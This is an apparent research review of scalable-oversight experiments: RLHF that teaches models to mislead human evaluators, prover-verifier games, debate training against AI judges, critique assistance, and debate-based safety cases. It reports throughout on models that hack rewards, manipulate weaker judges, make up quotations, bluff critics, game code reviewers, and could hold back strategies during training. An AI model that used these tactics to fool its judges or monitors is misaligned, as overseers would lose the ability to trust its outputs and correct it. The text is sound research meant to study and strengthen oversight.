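In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment with human judges. They trained one small language model to answer two-choice questions about QuALITY stories and another to write programs. Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the story answers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests.

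Asking people for every training reward would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. For the story questions, they tried two models that predict human approval, one based on verdicts about similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded the assistant for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

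| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval did not come from more correct answers.

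In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. If about half of the model's answers were correct, the coin-toss formula gives an honesty advantage of 0.14 before training and −0.17 afterwards. For the second reward, the advantage falls from 0.18 to 0.04.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models got better at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not training in general. The evaluators had not become lazy either. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

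The programming reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). True correctness correlated with their verdicts less strongly, at 0.49. Optimising for the reward was therefore a reasonable proxy for optimising for these evaluators' approval, even though a program can easily pass two simple tests and still be wrong.

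After training, the models' errors mostly lacked the signs that had given them away. Their invented evidence was more plausible, and their arguments no longer switched sides halfway through. Their wrong programs were harder to read and passed the tests evaluators wrote. A deliberate liar would make the same changes to the accidental errors in ordinary trials, but no one had asked the models to make them.

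The models were small and may have been unable to produce the right answers, so the experiment does not show deliberate deception. Training made their wrong answers more convincing (a higher w_F) without making wrong answers more common (a lower q). A detector that almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than chance on these models. Tests on models told or trained to deceive may therefore be a poor guide to what approval training produces.

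Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to prevent the problem by training the judge too. In this OpenAI project, a large model called the *prover* wrote solutions to grade-school maths problems, and a much smaller *verifier* estimated whether each was correct. In its helpful role, the prover was rewarded most for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that convinced it. Each round began by training a new verifier on earlier provers' solutions and the true answers.

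In the main human study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution and made about 16,000 judgments. Solutions from a prover trained only to get the right answer became hard for people to judge. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round. By the end, they were as easy to judge as those from before training, and many more of them were correct, though fewer than with the prover trained only for correctness.

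Kirchner and colleagues also report that people got worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on, but the evidence for this is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their accuracy, and the researchers call the pilot potentially flawed. The sneaky role also can't show whether rewarding approval alone would lead a model to lie, because its reward required wrong answers.

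A less prominent experiment in the same paper does address that question. The researchers dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's approval. Here q did fall. The prover started out fairly good at these problems, but its accuracy fell below 20% as it learned what the verifier would accept. Retraining the verifier on the resulting mistakes generally delayed the collapse, and some verifiers prevented it for all 8,000 training steps. This retraining requires an answer key, which overseers often lack.

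Both studies used models that are several generations old, so the rates they found are not estimates for current systems. But they established that the two curves can diverge under ordinary training, and that a falsehood that convinces an automatic judge can also convince people.

### Training debaters with an AI judge

AI judges can give the enormous number of verdicts that long training runs need. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al.) used an AI judge to train both debaters and consultants. The model argued about stories that the judge could not read, and its reward was the judge's confidence in the side the model defended.

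Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, equivalent to an eight-point gain in honesty advantage. Consultancy training did not raise accuracy, although the share of the consultant's claims that the judge accepted rose from 36% to about 50%. Because accuracy did not rise and consultants defended the true answer half the time, w_T and w_F must both have risen by about 14 points, meaning the consultant became more persuasive whether its answer was true or false.

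The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words as before training, while the consultants apparently quoted fewer and repeated themselves more. The debaters' gains carried over to a different AI judge much better than the consultants' did. Training against an opponent seems to have made the debaters rely more on evidence and less on one judge's quirks. Debate training helped true arguments more than false ones, but the researchers assigned the sides, so the experiment doesn't show that a debater free to choose would argue for the truth.

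Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The team at Google DeepMind trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed unchanged and could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself.

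In the baseline, a *generator* wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, a *critic* first read the solution and wrote a short critique for the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes favoured the generator, it earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. One model learned both roles. Neither the judge nor the rewards depended on the answer key, which the researchers used only for measurement.

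They defined reward hacking as a decline in the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Their measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If a is the share of solutions that the judge accepts, then:

MCC = G·√(q(1 − q) / (a(1 − a)))

The coefficient therefore has the same sign as the honesty advantage, but its size also depends on how many solutions are correct and how many the judge accepts.

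| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge who has read a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate. The generator relied increasingly on manipulation instead of mathematics, and one manipulative behaviour appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The generator's accuracy fell from a level it had already reached, so training led it away from correct solutions it was able to produce. This makes the result stronger evidence about incentives than the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

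With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer. The two-point difference in peak accuracy is modest, but it closes about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is too high because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

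The baseline's decline after its peak matters more, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training it. In practice, it could end up far below 72.6%.

Part of that stability could come from slower training, which would by itself delay reward hacking. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. At the same step, the debating generator had therefore trained much less than the baseline. However, neither player seemed to improve much after about 40% of the steps, which looks more like a plateau than a slow start. A baseline trained at the same reduced rate would help settle this.

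Two simpler remedies made things worse. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, reward hacking happened faster. Solutions written in short numbered steps peaked at a lower quality and then deteriorated faster.

The researchers also found that training with rewards from an AI judge carried over to new problems better than training with rewards from the answer key. They suspect this is because a model can exploit a weakness in the judge on almost any question, while mathematical skill is specific to the problem. If so, a model could learn to exploit the judge on a few questions and then do it on almost any other.

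### A critic that may lie

The critic was prompted to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did later, because its reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution. It ended up behaving just like a critic prompted to find the strongest evidence against the generator.

The reward also outweighed the instruction when the researchers told some generators to give wrong answers. Training on the judge's approval brought their accuracy back to about the usual peak, apparently because solving the problem was at that stage an easier way to win than defending an error. Telling a model to be honest is therefore no substitute for rewarding honesty, and a model that lies when told to may stop once lying no longer earns it more reward.

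These successes depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 visible words. Without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it eventually won almost every exchange. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, add that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. When a judge rejects nearly everything, w_T and w_F are both close to zero, so G is too, and the generator gains almost nothing by being right.

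The 150-word limit may also prevent useful criticism, since some errors take more words to explain. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Even with the limit, critics quibbled over the wording of problems and sometimes relied on emphatic language.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, and compare it to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. Users would see only the generator's first answer, so the method aims to make only that answer honest, which is a narrower goal than an honest assistant. It would be unsafe to show the critic's advice to a person who took it at face value. The same model learns both roles, so practice as a critic might make it more willing to mislead people elsewhere, and accuracy on maths problems can't show whether it does.

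Another experiment suggests that the judge limits what honest criticism can achieve. The researchers trained a critic with the answer key, either to classify solutions itself or to convince the judge of the right verdict. It learned to classify them reasonably well but made slow progress at convincing the judge. The judge may have too rarely changed its verdict in response to criticism, or its verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

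The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. Critics now bluffed and made up quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the generator reply restored its accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. The replies were often as aggressive as the critiques, so the answers improved without a better standard of debate.

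### Why another debate experiment found more reward hacking

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a similar 2026 experiment by Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau, who also trained a generator and a critic on maths problems with a weaker AI as the judge. The generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse.

The two experiments differed in several ways:

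| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Contest problems with plenty of room to improve | An easier dataset that the model had nearly mastered |
| Model being trained | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Reasoning before answering | Hidden reasoning | Restricted to 768 tokens (word fragments) |
| Reward hacking | Less than in the baseline | Worse as training continued |

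Kenton's team thinks that the easy problems led the other researchers to weaken their model artificially by cutting its reasoning short. That is plausible, but the team's own critics also took over when they could write at length, so its word limit may explain as much of the contrast as its harder problems do. The experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference was decisive.

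The generator's accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse. Suppose that 70% of solutions are correct, and that the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. The judge is right 81% of the time. Harsh critiques then cut these acceptance rates to 30% and 5%. The judge is now right only about half the time, so its verdicts are of little use to anyone who wants to know whether a particular solution is right. But a correct solution is six times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so training still rewards the generator for being correct.

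Careful reward design does not guarantee such an outcome. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on the prover–estimator protocol from the theory section. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but still describe their study as one of incentive misalignment.

### When a critic improves the reward

Full training runs are expensive, so *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), from the research group Arcadia Alignment, used a cheaper substitute. A model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers selected those that the judge scored highest. This selection favours whatever the judge prefers but leaves the model unchanged.

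Even mild selection can have a large effect. Suppose one answer in 20 is wrong but more convincing to the judge than any correct answer. A randomly chosen answer will be one of these 5% of the time, but the judge's favourite out of 20 will be one 64% of the time. Optimising a model for approval can therefore make an effective lie dominate its answers, even if the lie was once so rare that it barely affected the average.

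The researchers tested this on 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main debater. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score made them more convincing but less accurate. On the puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic offset the damage on programming and proofs. Letting the generator reply to the critic helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs.

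Also selecting the most effective critiques had no measurable effect on accuracy. This seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiments, where critics that did not learn alongside the generator worked no better than no critic. Both results may be right, because training can teach a generator to beat a fixed critic, while selection can't. Arcadia Alignment's researchers suggest that a stronger critic might start to matter once the generator begins to exploit the fixed one. Their sample was also too small to detect a modest benefit.

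The critic's ability relative to the judge matters too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measured how accurately weaker models labelled stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. It did not train any models. The answering model chose its own answer, and the critic could agree or disagree with it.

Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The honesty advantage therefore rose by roughly the same amount. In the other two pairings, the critic made no clear difference.

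The experiments succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) gives an example of each outcome. In the successful one, a program was supposed to reject impossible requests for a certain kind of tree diagram but let some through. Working alone, the judge repeated the supplied examples and approved the program. A critic then pointed to a request for a total of 3 when the smallest possible total was 5, and the judge worked through the case and changed its verdict.

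In the pairing that failed, a critic correctly said that a program would go wrong when the input was zero, but the judge dismissed this by describing a safeguard the program did not contain. When judges in that pairing reached correct verdicts, they had done their own checking 82% of the time without a critic but only 31% of the time with one. In the successful pairings, replies after the first critique made almost no difference.

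These critics were not rewarded in training for getting answers rejected, whereas the DeepMind critics were, and stopped conceding. A judge who benefits from a sincere critic could do badly once that critic learns which objections work, so a test before training can't guarantee that the two conditions will still hold afterwards. Elasky and colleagues similarly say their results do not show that models trained on the improved labels would get better or remain robust.

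### What carries over to human judges

If a judge accepts some false claims more readily than true ones, training rewards the assistant for making those claims, whether the judge is a person or an AI. Wen and colleagues showed that models can learn to mislead people without training on those people's verdicts. More hopefully, Kirchner and colleagues found that when solutions became easier for small models to check, they also became easier for people to check.

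A generator that manipulates the judging process may fool another language model but look absurd to a person, and people may be vulnerable to things that an AI judge ignores. The accuracy figures from the DeepMind experiment therefore can't be used to predict how debate training would turn out with human judges. A word limit that restrained the experiment's critics might also be too generous or too strict when the judges are people.

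Unlike a frozen judge model, people also change during an experiment. They can get tired, but they can also notice a repeated trick or ask a colleague. This advantage is smaller in practice because developers usually train the assistant against a fixed model of human approval. To stop the assistant from exploiting a new trick for the rest of the training run, someone would have to notice the trick and update that model.

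Kenton and colleagues argue that human judges may not be the right comparison, because developers are likely to use one generation of AI to judge the next. People would then write the rules and audit the results, but they could still be fooled during the audit. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few answers may see a false improvement for the same reason their evaluators did. A useful experiment would show people answers from the start, middle and end of debate training and measure how often they accept the wrong ones.

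A further problem is that audits of open-ended work have no answer key. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest substituting a more powerful AI judge that is kept out of training. But in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict learned to write adversarial outputs that scored well with a stronger reference judge and on a common benchmark. The training judges had learned from the reference judge's own reasoning, so they may have shared its weaknesses. When two judges approve the same answer, it may only mean that both accepted the same falsehood.

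## How evidence of better accuracy has been cited as evidence of safe oversight

Companies and researchers who plan to use AI to help supervise advanced AI cite many of these experiments. It is easy to read too much into the results by taking higher average accuracy as proof that people can detect lies, success against accidental errors as success against deliberate ones, or an improvement over random consultancy as an improvement over ordinary assistance, or by applying results from AI judges to people. Laboratory plans, papers, a talk and a safety case provide examples, but too few to show how common these mistakes are. In most of the examples, the authors acknowledge the missing step.

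### Critics that find more flaws

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) announced the summary experiment by Saunders and colleagues. People who saw AI critiques found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries than people who did not. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) listed this result as progress in training models to assist human evaluators, and added that it held for "plausible looking but incorrect summaries".

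OpenAI tested critiques on flaws that writers had hidden on purpose, so it was not extrapolating from accidental errors. Critiques raised the share of people who spotted a hidden flaw from 27% to 45%, a relative gain of 67%. But the critic was trying to help the judges, and they still missed 55% of the hidden flaws. If the system being overseen gains from every flaw that gets through, that miss rate matters more than the relative gain.

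Elsewhere in the plan, OpenAI says it believes that checking alignment research is much easier than doing it, especially with AI help. The experiment gives this claim little support, since people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, and OpenAI had said the task was not difficult. To its credit, OpenAI called the claim a belief and warned that AI assistance could "scale up or amplify even subtle inconsistencies, biases, or vulnerabilities" in the assistant.

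*My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* objects that OpenAI's measures of progress are "unlikely to scale to powerful systems that develop incentives to deceive us". The same objection applies to counts of flaws found with an honest critic. A former colleague of the OpenAI team claimed less for the study in an Alignment Forum post, also titled *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*. The post calls this kind of help "a critical step" in realistic alignment plans, which does not imply that it is sufficient.

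OpenAI made a similar claim about its code critic, CriticGPT. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that people reviewing code with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time", and called this a step towards evaluating advanced systems. That figure describes the reviews, but the purpose of the reviews is to train better models. McAleese and colleagues write that they would have liked to compare models trained with and without the critiques, but this was too expensive, so they "assume" that catching more bugs leads to better models.

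They also give a reason why it might not: "new consistent biases in labels may degrade RLHF performance" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of bug, and raters working alone miss 20% of each kind. With a critic, they catch nine kinds every time and always miss the tenth. The share of bugs they miss falls from 20% to 10%, but the most effective lie, passing off code with the tenth kind of bug as correct, now succeeds every time instead of one time in five. Training a model on these ratings would therefore reward the tenth kind of bug more often.

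In Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues cite both critique studies only as evidence that critiques help raters find problems. They treat honesty under pressure as a separate question. Debate works only if it is harder for a liar to avoid exposure than for an opponent to refute the lie, and they describe whether this is true as "a major focus of current work".

### Assistants that are usually right

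In a reply to a reader of their post about the fact-checking study, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues come closer to treating accuracy as protection against lies. They warn that AI systems could learn to "collude, deceive, and sabotage", and argue that combining human and AI strengths "may lead to a more robust signal" than relying on either alone.

Jain and colleagues measured accuracy with an honest model, and nobody checked its high-confidence ratings. The 91.3% accuracy of their best combination is therefore not evidence that it would withstand sabotage. The "may" in the reply is still reasonable, because the reply mainly defends keeping people involved at all, and people can't catch anything if they aren't involved.

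*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which comments on proposed code changes. The reviewer uses the same underlying model as Codex, the company's coding agent, so the team watches for signs that the model is learning to "subtly game or avoid its own checks". In everyday use, developers changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, and after 53% of its comments on changes written by people. The team took these rates as a sign that "oversight is not being meaningfully weakened".

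This comparison covers only the problems that the reviewer raised. Suppose Codex learned to hide half its bugs from the reviewer. The reviewer would comment less often, but its comments on the remaining bugs could be as useful as before, so the 46% could stay the same. The drop in comments would look like an improvement in the code. Trębacz and colleagues also report fewer bug fixes after changes go live, but that measure leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

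The researchers concede that there is "no clean direct measurement" of gaming. In another test, with a little less reassuring result, they gave the reviewer less computing time, and its detection of known problems fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. A more direct test would reward a copy of Codex for getting planted bugs past the reviewer and count how many got through.

The number of checks human reviewers perform is similarly weak evidence of safe oversight. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing coding agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some tasks than on others.

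*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in businesses, cites both assistance and debate studies but doesn't use a success rate from either. It treats the success rate of human review as "a measured quantity or an explicit deployment assumption". This is a good rule, but a rate measured on accidental errors is still only an assumption when applied to deliberate ones.

### Random consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training

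In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher from the New York University experiments described random consultancy as "the stand in for RLHF". Human judges had been more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The speaker took this as evidence that, once debaters are strong enough, "we really should be using debate for hard tasks".

Open consultancy is the better comparison for accuracy, because an assistant trained on human feedback chooses its own answer and is usually right. Kenton and colleagues made that comparison and found that debate did no better. Random consultancy, in which a coin toss decides the answer the assistant argues for, is easier to defend as a test of incentives, because it shows how well a false answer would do if the assistant gave one. In the New York experiments with human advisers, lies won 40% of consultancies but only 16% of debates, a real advantage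 for debate, at least against the lies those advisers thought of.

The speaker also described results from Khan and colleagues, in which judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning. The speaker called this evidence that "if we keep optimizing the stronger AI, we'll be in good shape". Khan's team assigned the debaters' sides, so higher accuracy does mean a larger honesty advantage. But the debaters had not trained against the judge and could not choose when to lie. The speaker also drew this distinction later in the talk, saying that researchers had shown that "the supervisor can get higher accuracy" but were still far from "training models to be robustly truthful".

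### AI judges as stand-ins for people

In the same research, more persuasive consultants had the opposite effect and made the judge less accurate. The speaker cautioned that the AI judge in that comparison was too easy to exploit, because it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. That alone limits its accuracy. If w_T and w_F average 0.9, the honesty advantage can't exceed 0.2 (1.0 against 0.8), and accuracy under a coin toss can't exceed 60%. Human judges in the New York experiments believed human consultants only about 64% of the time, so consultancy's poor result with this AI judge may not apply to them.

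Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues write that "Debate significantly outperforms both RLHF and Consultancy for incentivizing alignment". Their stand-in for RLHF was a protocol they call Propaganda, in which GPT-4o-mini read a single argument and estimated the probability that the argument's answer was correct. No person rated anything, and the researchers did not train any models on the ratings. They did measure the right thing, how much more reward an assistant gets for arguing for the truth than for a falsehood, but only with one weak AI judge on school maths problems.

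A weak AI judge can also make a method look worse than it would with human judges because, as Shah and colleagues point out, it may follow arguments too poorly to give a useful signal. The evidence reviewed earlier does not show whether AI judges usually overstate or understate how well a method would work with people. Rahman's AI judges were more accurate than the human participants, while in the October 2026 debates on scientific developments, people improved and some of the models got worse.

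### A null result does not mean that lies win

It is also a mistake to conclude that lying works better than honesty because an assistant fails to raise accuracy. In the experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, consultancy scored far below the judge working alone, so listening to the consultant made the judgments worse. But the score was still positive: by their formula, the judge gave true claims a probability 14 to 19 points higher than false ones. If approval is the only reward, honesty was therefore still rewarded more on average, and lying would be rewarded more only if the gap were negative.

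Recchia and colleagues avoid this mistake by writing that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". Their sample size is one reason for caution. They recruited 106 people to give the study a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four questions out of 48, or about eight percentage points. But GPT-4 was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so if people had accepted its wrong answers ten percentage points less often, overall accuracy would have risen by only 2.5 points. An eight-point gain from better error detection alone would have required people to accept wrong answers about 33 points less often. A method could therefore make people considerably better at catching errors without this study finding a significant change in accuracy.

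### What evidence of uplift is good for

Uplift still matters for incentives, because a judge who can't tell true claims from false ones can't reward honesty. If people do no better than chance when a coin toss decides which side the assistant argues, the method has failed, however appealing it is in theory.

Most errors that current assistants make may also be unintended. Suppose that people accept 1,000 wrong answers, of which 990 are mistakes and ten are lies. A method that halves the accepted mistakes prevents 495 errors, while a perfect lie detector prevents ten. An ordinary trial may therefore be the right evidence for a hospital choosing a diagnostic assistant this year. The argument is weaker when an assistant is being trained, because optimising for approval can make even unintended errors more convincing, as Wen and colleagues found.

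Some experiments measure both quantities at once. When a coin toss assigns the assistant's side and there is an unassisted comparison, the honesty advantage starts at 2·A0 − 1 and ends at 2·A(½) − 1, so

Change in honesty advantage = 2 × uplift

The seven-point rise in accuracy in Rahman's debates therefore means that the honesty advantage rose by about 0.14. In such a study, we can infer from higher accuracy that people got better at rejecting the average falsehood in the experiment, but not the most convincing one available.

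### What a debate-based safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out what such an argument would need if a developer relied on debate. They imagine a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, then sends back something like a research paper. The danger is that it could sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

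The developer trains the agent with prover–estimator debate and has to defend four claims: that training has brought the agent close to the best possible play, that an agent playing this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, that this share stays small during use, and that the setting can tolerate that many errors. Buhl and colleagues break these claims down further, and studies of assistance do not measure most of the resulting requirements.

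| Requirement | Evidence that Buhl and colleagues propose | What existing experiments offer |
|---|---|---|
| Training has found nearly the best strategies | Levelling-off of rewards, plus proof that the model is not avoiding better strategies | Some training runs level off, but better strategies may remain |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | A mathematical proof | Examples of arguments that defeat simpler forms of debate |
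| People's verdicts have limited systematic error | Trial debates, checked against known answers where possible | Debates, consultancies and planted errors with human judges |
| Simulated judges closely match people | Tests showing that the judge model lacks the ability to scheme | A few comparisons of AI judges and people, with mixed results |
| Small changes in the judgments do not change the conclusion | None yet | Almost nothing |
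| Errors do not become more common during use | Continued training on debates about the agent's work | Nothing direct |
| The remaining errors cannot add up to serious harm | Analysis of possible attacks, and limits on what the agent can do | Nothing direct |

Experiments with human judges mainly address the third requirement, and only in part. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to "wash out over the course of training", so they need a limit on consistent errors rather than a figure for average accuracy. They admit that nobody knows how low that limit must be. Results from topics with checkable answers may not carry over to other topics, and people may have biases that researchers have not noticed.

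As a final check on the agent's work, the developer runs several debates about each paper and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. If each debate has an independent 20% chance of passing a false paper, the paper will pass five debates about three times in 10,000. But if the judges all share the blind spot that the paper exploits, it will pass all five. The rule can also reject true papers. A true paper with an independent 90% chance of passing each debate would pass all five only 59% of the time.

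Exploration is a separate problem, because a model might deliberately avoid a winning strategy in training so that training does not reinforce it. For example, it might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. No measurement of judges can rule this out. Buhl and colleagues suggest several approaches, such as training one debater further while keeping the other fixed, to see whether the fixed debater's reward falls. But they say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

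The safety case sketch cites the debate experiments cautiously. It says that debate has improved accuracy when debaters had more information than judges, but that "so far this has not generalised" to settings where the judge can see as much as the debaters. It calls its own argument "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying systems after development, whereas established safety engineering manages hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies less to the sketch than to most such cases, because the sketch's argument covers how the developer trains the agent and keeps retraining it during use.

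### Which designs support which claims

| Design | Does assistance raise accuracy in ordinary use? | Do people accept true claims more often than false ones? | Does the truth pay at least as well as the best lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Cannot say | Yes, if the assumptions hold | Yes, for some protocols, if the assumptions hold |
| Trials of ordinary assistance | Yes, with an unassisted group | For accidental errors, if results are split by whether the AI was right | Cannot confirm |
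| Planted errors | Only after adjusting for how often real errors occur | For the errors planted | Cannot confirm |
| Studies of honest critics | Yes, for finding flaws | Only if researchers also count good answers wrongly rejected | Cannot confirm |
| Open consultancy without further training | Yes, with an unassisted group | For the model's own mistakes | Cannot confirm |
| Random consultancy | No, because half the advice is false | For the lies tested | Cannot confirm |
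| Debate with assigned sides | Only if people would actually use debates | For the lies tested | Cannot confirm |
| Training on the judge's approval | Only if people then test the trained model | For the errors that training produces | Cannot confirm, but searches hardest for a counterexample |

Any of the experiments could refute the last claim by showing that people accept some kind of lie more often than the truth, but none can confirm it, because people might still fall for a lie that nobody has tried.

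### A study that would measure both

One experiment could estimate uplift and test the incentive at the same time. It needs questions with trusted answers and five groups of judgments:

- Judges work without assistance, which gives A0.
- The assistant chooses its own side, which gives its honesty rate and the uplift in ordinary use.
- The assistant defends the true answer, which gives w_T.
- The assistant defends a false answer, which gives w_F for ordinary instructed lies.
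- The assistant uses false arguments optimised to persuade, which gives an estimate of the highest w_F.

The basic comparison between true and false claims takes surprisingly few judgments. Suppose the true rates are w_T = 0.84 and w_F = 0.63, close to those in Rahman's consultancies. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% significance test, the number of independent judgments per group is:

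n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [w_T(1 − w_T) + w_F(1 − w_F)] / (w_T − w_F)²

n = 7.84 × (0.134 + 0.233) / 0.044 ≈ 65

The 0.84 in the first bracket is the standard value for 80% power and only happens to equal w_T.

If each person makes several judgments, the study needs more judgments in total, because some people are more trusting than others. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per person in a group and ρ measures how alike one person's judgments are. With ten judgments per person and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 124 judgments from 13 people.

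Sixty-five judgments per group would show that a gap exists without measuring it well. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.36. The other comparisons need larger samples:

| Comparison | Example | Independent judgments per group |
|---|---|---|
| True claims against ordinary lies | 84% against 63% accepted | About 65 |
| Own choice of side against no assistance | 70% against 60% correct | About 350 |
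| True claims against optimised lies | 84% against 78% accepted | About 670 |

The last row is the expensive one, and it matters most for incentives. An online experiment could still cover it, since DeVerna and colleagues recruited more than 2,000 people.

People become wary when they are told many lies, so the assigned claims should be rare. Each person could answer ten questions. The assistant would choose its side on nine of them and be assigned a true or false claim on the other, which would come at a random point. This would keep trust close to its everyday level. Nobody would contribute two judgments to the same assigned group, so the correction for repeated judging would not apply there.

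To find the optimised lies, researchers could have a model write many false arguments for each question, try them on a pilot group and keep the ones that most people accept. They would then need to retest those arguments on new judges, because some will have done well in the pilot by luck. The search should also cover which questions to lie about, since a real liar could choose. True arguments should go through the same selection, and the 670 judgments of true claims should use the ones selected. Otherwise the study would compare the most persuasive lies with true arguments that hadn't been selected for persuasiveness. The researchers should also report how many arguments they tried, because a longer search might have found a more persuasive lie.
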